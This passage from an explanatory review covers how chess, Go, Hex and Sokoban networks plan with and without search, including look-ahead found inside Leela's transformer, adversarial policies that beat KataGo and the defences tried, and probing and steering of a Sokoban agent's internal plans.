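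The network also did worse at Chess960 in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments in which it played 100 games against each of five versions of Stockfish, weakened by adding noise. In ordinary chess the network came third of the six players, with 61% of the points. In Chess960 it came fifth, with 36%, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides so that the network took over from sound positions. The weakened engines ranked in the same order relative to each other in both games.

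On Lichess, however, the network's ratings were almost equal, at 1550 in fast ordinary games and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorized openings, and so are hurt as much as the network when the starting pieces are shuffled. The ratings only weakly support this. People made up 57% of the network's opponents in Chess960 but only 14% in the ordinary games. The network also lost 63% of its Chess960 games, against opponents with much higher ratings.

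### A side with no king to checkmate

The fourth grade of novelty, a change in what counts as winning, was tested with a variant called Horde. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece, while White still wins by checkmate. The network came last, with 76 wins in 500 games against a version of Stockfish that supports such variants. It made legal moves 96% of the time.

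Mészáros and colleagues report that the network did better as Black, the side with the new aim, and credit it with adapting to that aim. They give 76 wins as Black in their text, but their table shows that 76 is the total for both colours (31 as White and 45 as Black). Black also had the easier task, winning 613 of the 1,000 games that the five engines played among themselves. This advantage is enough to explain the network's slightly better record as Black.

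A simpler account could also explain the wins. Capturing undefended pieces is good in ordinary chess too, and a player who keeps doing it will sometimes clear the board of pawns. The network's input doesn't include the aim of the game, so the missing king was the only sign that the aim had changed. A search program playing Horde needs a new test for when the game is won, but can then use its old procedure unchanged. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde without that new test.

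Neither study altered how a piece moves, so both provide little evidence about changed rules. Their results also can't be placed on a single scale, because Mészáros and colleagues trained on far less information per position. A best move doesn't show how good the alternatives were. In a direct comparison of small networks, Ruoss and colleagues found that a network trained on best moves solved 66% of puzzles, while one trained on action-values solved 83%. When all the training data came from the same games, the network trained on action-values was also 492 Elo points stronger. A network that learned more in ordinary chess might lose either less or more of its performance when the board changes.

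### Searchless chess in 2026

Newer networks are stronger and need far less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 191 million parameters, trained to reproduce the choices of Leela's tree search. It treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and adjusts the links between squares to reflect how pieces move. In a tournament that fixed the 270-million-parameter network's rating at 2299, Chessformer reached 2374 by naming a move in one pass, with about a fifty-sixth of the computation. When it scored every legal move, it reached 2466, close to AlphaZero's 2470 with 400 simulations in the earlier tournament, though the two tournaments share only a few players.

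In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski tried to improve this network by having it play itself without search. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 points. The training mostly promoted moves that the original network ranked just below its first choice. In 390 positions from the puzzle set, the original network had given the right move a probability below 5%, and the two best-performing training methods found the right move in none of them.

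The original network solved fewer forced mates as the lines got longer: 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer puzzles require more correct moves, but the first move also gets harder to find when the mate is further away. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If those positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, the network must find the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three.

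Puzzle scores can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network on puzzle solutions alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original network. The training had improved its tactics in positions chosen by someone else but damaged its play in the positions it reached in its own games.

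Researchers disagree about how to describe this level of play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls the same network grandmaster-level and reports that it won all five games against a person rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", because the evidence from games against people comes from online blitz and that one short match, and nobody has tested such a network at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Ratings also depend heavily on the opponents. The 270-million-parameter network is rated 2299 in one pool and 2895 in another, and Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, rated it at 2505 against a weakened Stockfish. The 136-million-parameter version rated higher in that test, at 2584, so the larger network's advantage also depends on the opponent.

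Programs that search remain well ahead. On a standard list of engine ratings in April 2026, cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444, on a scale that can't be compared with those above. Search also remains useful with a better network. Monroe and colleagues found that replacing an older network with Chessformer raised the full, searching Leela by more than 100 points. Even a shallow search can help a weak player. Badanin found that looking three moves deep raised a small language model trained to play chess from 1687 to 2001, but made each move take about 30 times as long.

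## How a chess network looks ahead within a single pass

Ruoss and colleagues say their network plays without search, meaning that no program around it tries out continuations. The network itself could still work out later moves in its earlier layers, and their comparison of networks of different depths could not show whether it does.

Better evidence comes from the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, run without tree search. Ruoss and colleagues call the Leela network in their tournament convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, but the later papers describe a transformer. Other versions of Leela are convolutional, so the label may be a mistake or refer to a different version. Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a transformer with about 100 million parameters.

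### Three ways to find a future move

This transformer keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates them in each of its 15 layers. Squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each layer. Each head gives each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares a weight that sets how much information passes from one square to the other. The network scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would likewise store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

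The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller version of Leela did not. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White mates with a rook on h4. Counting both sides' moves, the knight move is the first and the rook move is the third.

Activation patching tests whether activations in one part of a network affect its output. The researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by adding a piece, and chose alterations that changed Leela's output a lot but the smaller network's very little. They ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered puzzle. If the right move became less likely, the replaced activations had held information the network needed.

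In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Unsurprisingly, the altered square and the first move's landing square also matter. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%.

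The opponent's reply left no such trace, which is odd if the network works through a line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

Head 12 in layer 12 often had a large weight for passing information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Ablating this one weight, which means setting it to zero, lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Ablating the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

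Other heads have weights that follow how a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles that continue past the third move, the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The network therefore seems to use information about what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

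The third method, probing, trains a small model to predict a particular fact from the activations. Given the first move's landing square, a probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy from the activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Probing can only show that the information is present, but patching and ablation show that the network uses it.

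Jenner and colleagues make these claims only for difficult tactical positions, and only for a single line of play in each.

### Signs of a second line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied longer lines of moves in the same network. Probes could still extract some information about the seventh move (the player's fourth), but with low accuracy.

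The network depended on later moves more in some types of position than in others. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth move had captured the piece moved on the third move, on a different square. It had almost no effect when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most in lines that ended in checkmate, and a different head mattered more in other lines. These differences suggest specialized mechanisms more than one general procedure for calculating moves, although the same head did seem to be used for both the third and fifth moves.

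To look for signs that the network compares lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move's landing square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Some of this is arithmetic, because when one of the two probabilities falls the other tends to rise, but it still means that each first move's score depends on a later move in its own line. In puzzles where both lines began with a piece moving to a square and being captured there, head 12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

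If the network is predicting the result of each line, this is a small search. It could instead be recognizing two familiar tactical patterns and scoring each. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that appear and then vanish

A network can look ahead to a winning line and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026) by reading a move from every layer of the same network. Their method, an extension of the logit lens, switches off what the later layers would add and passes the unfinished activations to the part of the network that chooses moves. In their tournament, the moves read from layer 10 had a rating of 1082. Adding just the last layer raised the rating from 1670 to 2268.

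They applied much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but looked for puzzles that the network gets wrong even though an earlier layer ranks the right move first. They found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. In every one, the network finds the rest of the player's moves once the right first move has been played. They saw the same pattern in every other Leela network they checked, but ran their causal tests on only one network.

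In one dropped puzzle, Black's queen can capture on f1 with check and force mate on the next move. Any other move leaves Black losing by more than four pawns, according to Stockfish. The network instead retreats the queen to c8. The table shows this puzzle beside the knight sacrifice on g6, which the network plays correctly. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, and the output follows layer 14.

| Read from | Queen takes on f1 (wins, but dropped) | Queen to c8 (played instead) | Knight to g6 (wins, and played) |
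|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% | 9.8% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Layer 4 | 47.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Layer 8 | 51.8% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% | 35.3% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 53.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 33.2% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 70.7% |

The capture on f1 is the most probable move from layer 0 on, probably just because early layers tend to give captures and checks high probability, and this move is both. The second most probable move in those layers is usually another queen capture with check, on h2, which is a blunder. At layer 12 the probability of the winning capture jumps from 60% to 88%. Head 12 in that layer carries information back from the third move, so the timing fits look-ahead. The last two layers then cut the probability to 5.8%, and two queen retreats, to c8 and d7, together get 62%. Setting the one weight in head 12 to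 zero lowers the capture's final probability further, to 1.0%, so look-ahead still raises that probability even though the capture is no longer the top move.

In the g6 puzzle, the top choice at layer 4 is a rook move that attacks Black's queen, with 69%. The knight sacrifice becomes the top choice only at layer 9. Its percentage also falls at layer 13 but recovers at the last layer.

### How much of the solution comes from look-ahead

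The capture on f1 took an early lead, which points to a problem with the count of 8,648. A layer can rank the right move first simply because it is a check or a capture, and more than three quarters of the dropped solutions begin with a check. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three tests on these puzzles.

In the dropped puzzles, probes read off the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Patching showed signs of look-ahead in 85.9% of the 5,597 dropped puzzles suited to that test. In 2,068 of the puzzles with these signs, the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the one weight in head 12 removed it from first place in 29.9% of those 2,068 puzzles, compared with 9.8% when the researchers zeroed all the head's other weights. Also zeroing the matching weight in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. These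 are minimum figures because the information can also travel by other routes. Look-ahead is present in most of the dropped puzzles, but the ablations show that the right move's lead depended on it in only some.

The network has a second output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. In 97.0% of the dropped puzzles, the estimated chance of winning is higher after the right move than after the move the network plays. Each of these estimates comes from a fresh run of the network on the position after the move, so they don't show that the network rejects a move it rates more highly.

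The two outputs agree in the puzzle position itself. The average estimated chance of winning there is 21.6% in dropped puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. In the f1 puzzle, it is 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after. So the middle layers can favour a winning move while both outputs of the same pass miss the win.

### Steering against caution

The moves that replace the solutions are mostly safer. In 87% of the dropped puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They used formulas from an old version of Stockfish to measure how the moves favoured at each layer would affect features such as king safety. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

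To test whether this preference causes the errors, they used steering, which adds a fixed change to a network's activations as it runs. They used ordinary game positions to calculate a change that would make the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Adding it at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the dropped puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. Changes in random directions helped much less.

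Puzzles favour this kind of steering because they reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the dropped puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Part of its effect is therefore just to make the network play more aggressively, and some of the 71.7% may not be solutions that look-ahead had already found. The higher rate for dropped puzzles still supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides solutions the network has partly worked out.

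Training did not reward these errors. The network learns to match how often a tree search visits each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the dropped puzzles, the search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. These positions probably never came up in training. Giving up a piece usually loses, so a preference for safe moves helps the network in most games, but the preference carries over to the rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

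The network can therefore find a way through and not take it, because look-ahead is only one influence on its move and others can outweigh it. Someone who saw only the queen's retreat to c8 would conclude that the network had missed the capture. Studying the look-ahead alone might lead them to expect the capture instead.

With enough simulations, the full Leela program, which adds a search outside the network, recovers the dropped solutions because it tries the sacrifice and evaluates the position that follows. It would need fewer simulations if it took its first estimates from the second-to-last layer. But the last layer helps the search on puzzles the network already solves, and without that layer the network alone would play about 600 rating points worse.

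## Go networks with and without search against unfamiliar play

Leela's network learned to choose moves by matching the choices of a tree search, a method that comes from programs for the board games Go and Hex. Researchers have measured how much search still improves play in these games after the network has learned from it. They have also tested the programs against opponents trained to exploit their weaknesses, and even an enormous search helped little against one of these opponents.

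### How search trains the network

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero. It began with random play and knew only the rules. For any position, its network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

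1. The program plays against itself and runs 1,600 simulations before each move. A simulation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest Q + U at every point. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. U therefore favours moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried.
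2. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The program adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there.
3. The program converts the visit counts into probabilities π and picks its move from them. It stores the position, π and, once the game is over, the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training changes the network's weights θ to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The next games use the new network.

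The fourth step minimizes the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the positions that follow it turn out to have high values. The simulations keep returning to the move, and it ends up with 900 of the 1,600 visits. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move from 5% towards 56%. Each round distils the search into the network, and the better network makes the next search stronger.

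Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same loop and called it expert iteration. The search is the expert, which finds strong moves for one position at a time, and the network is the apprentice, which generalizes them to other positions. They used 9-by-9 Hex, a game in which a player wins by connecting two opposite sides of the board. A network trained on about 400,000 positions from a search with 10,000 simulations per move won 87 of 162 games against that search, so it played about as well as the search did.

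Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search. The guided search beat the original in 97% of games, whereas the original search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the unmodified version. As the loop continued, later networks comfortably beat earlier searches, so the network's stored skill had surpassed that of the searches that first produced it.

Search still made a large difference to AlphaGo Zero after its full 40 days of training. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 with the network alone, a gap so large that the network alone would hardly ever beat the version with search. Even so, the network alone was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015.

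### What search adds after training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 Hex networks of different sizes and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move on the 9-by-9 board. With ten times as much training compute, an agent needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well, for example about 4 positions per move instead of 64. This trade-off ends when the search is down to one position per move.

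Jones had expected training compute to be a much poorer substitute for search. His explanation amounts to the difference between direct and amortized optimization, because training has to cover every position the network might meet, while a search has to cover only one. The extra training takes nine times as much compute as the original training and removes fourteen fifteenths of the search on every move. It therefore reduces total compute once the agent would otherwise have used nearly ten times its original training compute on search.

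*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but the trade-off between training compute and run-time search was measured in Hex, in games against agents trained in the same way. An opponent that plays very differently could expose gaps in the stored skill that such games rarely reach.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied MuZero to find out where search is most useful. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned world model. The model predicts rewards, values and promising actions, but not the agent's future observations. They switched the deep search on and off at different stages in eight tasks, including 9-by-9 Go, video games and simulated robots. In the table, 0% is the score of an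 untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with one-step look-ahead to set training targets | 46.7% |
| To set training targets only | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training only | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| During training and when acting afterwards | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Search after training mattered a great deal only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. But the balance depends on the task. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports training MuZero on two simple control tasks and the video game Breakout. In all three, MuZero did much better with search than with its network alone.

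Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game, then tested whether search helped them in mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator helped more, but scores still levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and they also began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

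An accurate world model was therefore not enough, because the search still relied on the network's values, which can be misleading. In a test in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the agent tried each of the five possible actions in the exact simulator and took the one that led to the highest value. It did substantially worse than when it followed the network's action probabilities. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the values are least accurate after actions the agent rarely takes.

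Monte Carlo tree search partly avoids this problem by spending few visits on actions to which the network assigns a low probability. Jinke He and colleagues found a similar weakness in MuZero's learned model, which predicts rewards less accurately the more a policy differs from those that generated its training data. The network's probabilities offer some protection by keeping the search close to familiar behaviour, but they can also make it neglect a good action.

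### Two ways to beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes training opponents to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These adversaries learned through a version of the AlphaZero loop, but played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of themselves. When searching, they used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

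The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and under the computer rules KataGo was trained on, an area scores nothing for a player while enemy stones remain in it. KataGo passed before removing the stones, and the adversary then passed too and won on points.

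KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. Passing would have been reasonable with such a lead, so the games are evidence that KataGo misjudged the position, not that it had an aim other than winning. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so networks can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network had not learned to do so because its games against itself rarely produced similar positions.

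A little search solves this problem. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the standard version of this adversary, but 88% to a slower version that also simulated KataGo's search. With 16 visits, it lost only 8% to the slower version. With 32 or more, neither version could exploit it. Search probably helps because the game is only two passes from ending, so KataGo can search to the end and count the actual score.

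Wang and colleagues also fixed the problem with a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early. A second adversary, which they trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. In Go, connected stones form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The second adversary builds a small, safe group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, gradually fills the ring's liberties and captures it.

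| KataGo's search per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Won by the second adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits. The last row is based on just 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so even 58% would be remarkable.

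The adversary had a large advantage in preparation. Its training used 14% as much compute as KataGo's and targeted a single opponent that could not adapt. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. But Leela Zero has the same weakness. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

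### Why ten million visits are not enough

KataGo's search has the exact rules of Go as its world model, and those rules cover a ring, which is only an unusual arrangement of ordinary stones. But no practical amount of computing time lets the search follow every line to the end of the game. It has to stop at unfinished positions and use the network's value estimates, which are stored skill. When those estimates are wrong for rings, the errors occur throughout the search tree.

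KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture. If every position in the tree has almost the same value, Q does not separate good moves from bad ones, so U divides the visits roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities. If the capture is six moves deep and the network gives each of those moves a probability of 10%, that line receives about one visit in a million. A search of 4,096 visits would probably miss it, while one of 10 million would visit it about ten times.

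Once the search finds the capture, its estimate begins to fall, which fits the finding that KataGo judged these positions more accurately with more visits. By then it may be too late to save the ring. This calculation is simplified, but it shows why the number of visits needed to find a danger rises so steeply with how many moves ahead it lies. The early pass was only two moves from the end of the game, so a few dozen visits were enough.

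In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested an explanation for the network's mistake. Because the network is convolutional, it might count a group's liberties by passing running totals between neighbouring stones. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel around the loop and include the same liberties repeatedly. The network would then rate the ring as much safer than it is.

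In support of this, Wu reported that the misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in a thousand normal games, so training does little to teach the network a better way of counting. He was over 70% confident in this general account.

### Attempts at a defence

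From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network from May 2023 then won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original ring adversary without any search. Without this training, KataGo had not managed this even with 10 million visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

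Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points on the board. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

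| Defence | New adversary's method | Program's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Further positions added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversaries | Ring, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
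| Nine rounds of adversaries | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversaries | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result counts against the idea that convolution alone causes the weakness. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore the situations it misjudges. That is compatible with the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are rare in the training games.

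The defences made the programs harder to beat. The separately trained adversary in the table used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute and won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, but made little progress at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games, but in only 27% when the network used 65,536 visits. Search is therefore more useful when the network's stored judgement is better, although the ninth adversary and the one with the larger ring still won many games against very large searches.

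Defending against a known adversary takes relatively little compute. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defence. But KataGo's skill with one kind of ring did not carry over well to others, even those a person would find equally easy to handle. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that rings vary in size, number of liberties and whether the group inside is safe, among other things. The number of combinations is enormous, and an adversary needs to find only one that training has missed.

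In a different kind of mistake, the "gift", KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Although the network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, the developer found that its predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games, so the network may have learned to ignore the rule there. The developer says search corrects this mistake more easily than it corrects the rings because the whole mistake plays out within two or three moves.

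Tseng and colleagues also cite another group's 2024 experiment with a network that combined convolution and a transformer. The network evaluated a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable to them.

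## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without being given a planner

KataGo and AlphaGo Zero search because programmers wrote a tree search and connected it to a neural network. In 2019, DeepMind researchers trained an agent to play the puzzle game Sokoban without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. Later studies of similar agents found that training had produced a search procedure anyway.

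A Sokoban player walks around a small grid and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless the corner is a target. One wrong push can therefore make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. The levels used in this research have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge.

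*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory is laid out like the board. In the most studied version, each of three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. Before each move, the network runs the three layers in order three times, and it keeps its memory between moves. The agent was trained by model-free reinforcement learning. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every move.

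After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. An earlier design with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84% under the same conditions.

### Extra time and walking in circles

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from fairly few examples, and do better with more time. The DRC met all three expectations. After training on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate on new levels was just 6.5 percentage points below its rate on the training levels. An agent trained with four boxes lost only 3.5% of its performance when tested with seven.

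Researchers tested the effect of extra time by holding the agent still at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same picture. This improved results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

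*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific test of what the network does with the extra time, which the gain alone doesn't show. The agent starts beside a box at the mouth of a corridor, with a target in the entrance. Pushing the box onto that target earns a point but seals off the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. The agent has to push the first box aside instead. To solve at least half of these levels, it needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. A search that has to move along the corridor would produce this pattern.

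The agent also sometimes gains time by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every move lowers its score. Most of these circles begin within the first five moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions that could choose to wait. These agents waited more when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total time they spent waiting or circling stayed about the same. Most of the circles therefore seem to give the agent time to compute, and training probably reinforced them because they prevent pushes that make the level unsolvable.

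An agent needs memory to use time this way. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared Sokoban agents that carry their internal state from move to move with agents that don't. The agents with memory did better at all three computing budgets tested and needed only two to four layers. With the largest budget, those without memory were still improving at 16 layers. A two-layer agent with memory began with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves.

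### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues wanted evidence of planning from inside the network. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. These conditions don't require a separate world model.

For the first condition, they used probes like those in the chess studies. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each prediction used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, yet the probes did far better than others given the picture of the board instead. Over the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became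 more accurate while the agent waited.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because it consists of selected examples, mostly in levels the researchers built for the purpose. In some examples, the probes first showed a short route that could not work, then a longer one that could. In others, the agent planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

For the third condition, the researchers changed the plan and watched the agent. Each answer a probe can give has its own list of 32 weights, w. To make the network represent answer k at a square, they added these weights to the numbers g that the network held there:

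$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers did this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with weights from untrained probes.

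| Layer changed | Agent walked the long way | Same, untrained probe | Agent pushed the box the long way | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes often succeeded too, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to change the route. But the trained probes did much better in every case. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without extra thinking time. It solved many, still without extra time, once the researchers used similar changes to insert the part of the plan that it would otherwise have needed that time to find.

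Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, so the plan seems to be mainly about the boxes.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave a team of AI research agents a trained DRC and asked whether it plans, without showing them the published results. On average, the team recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings, but it did not discover that the DRC plans from both ends of a route.

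### How the network builds a route

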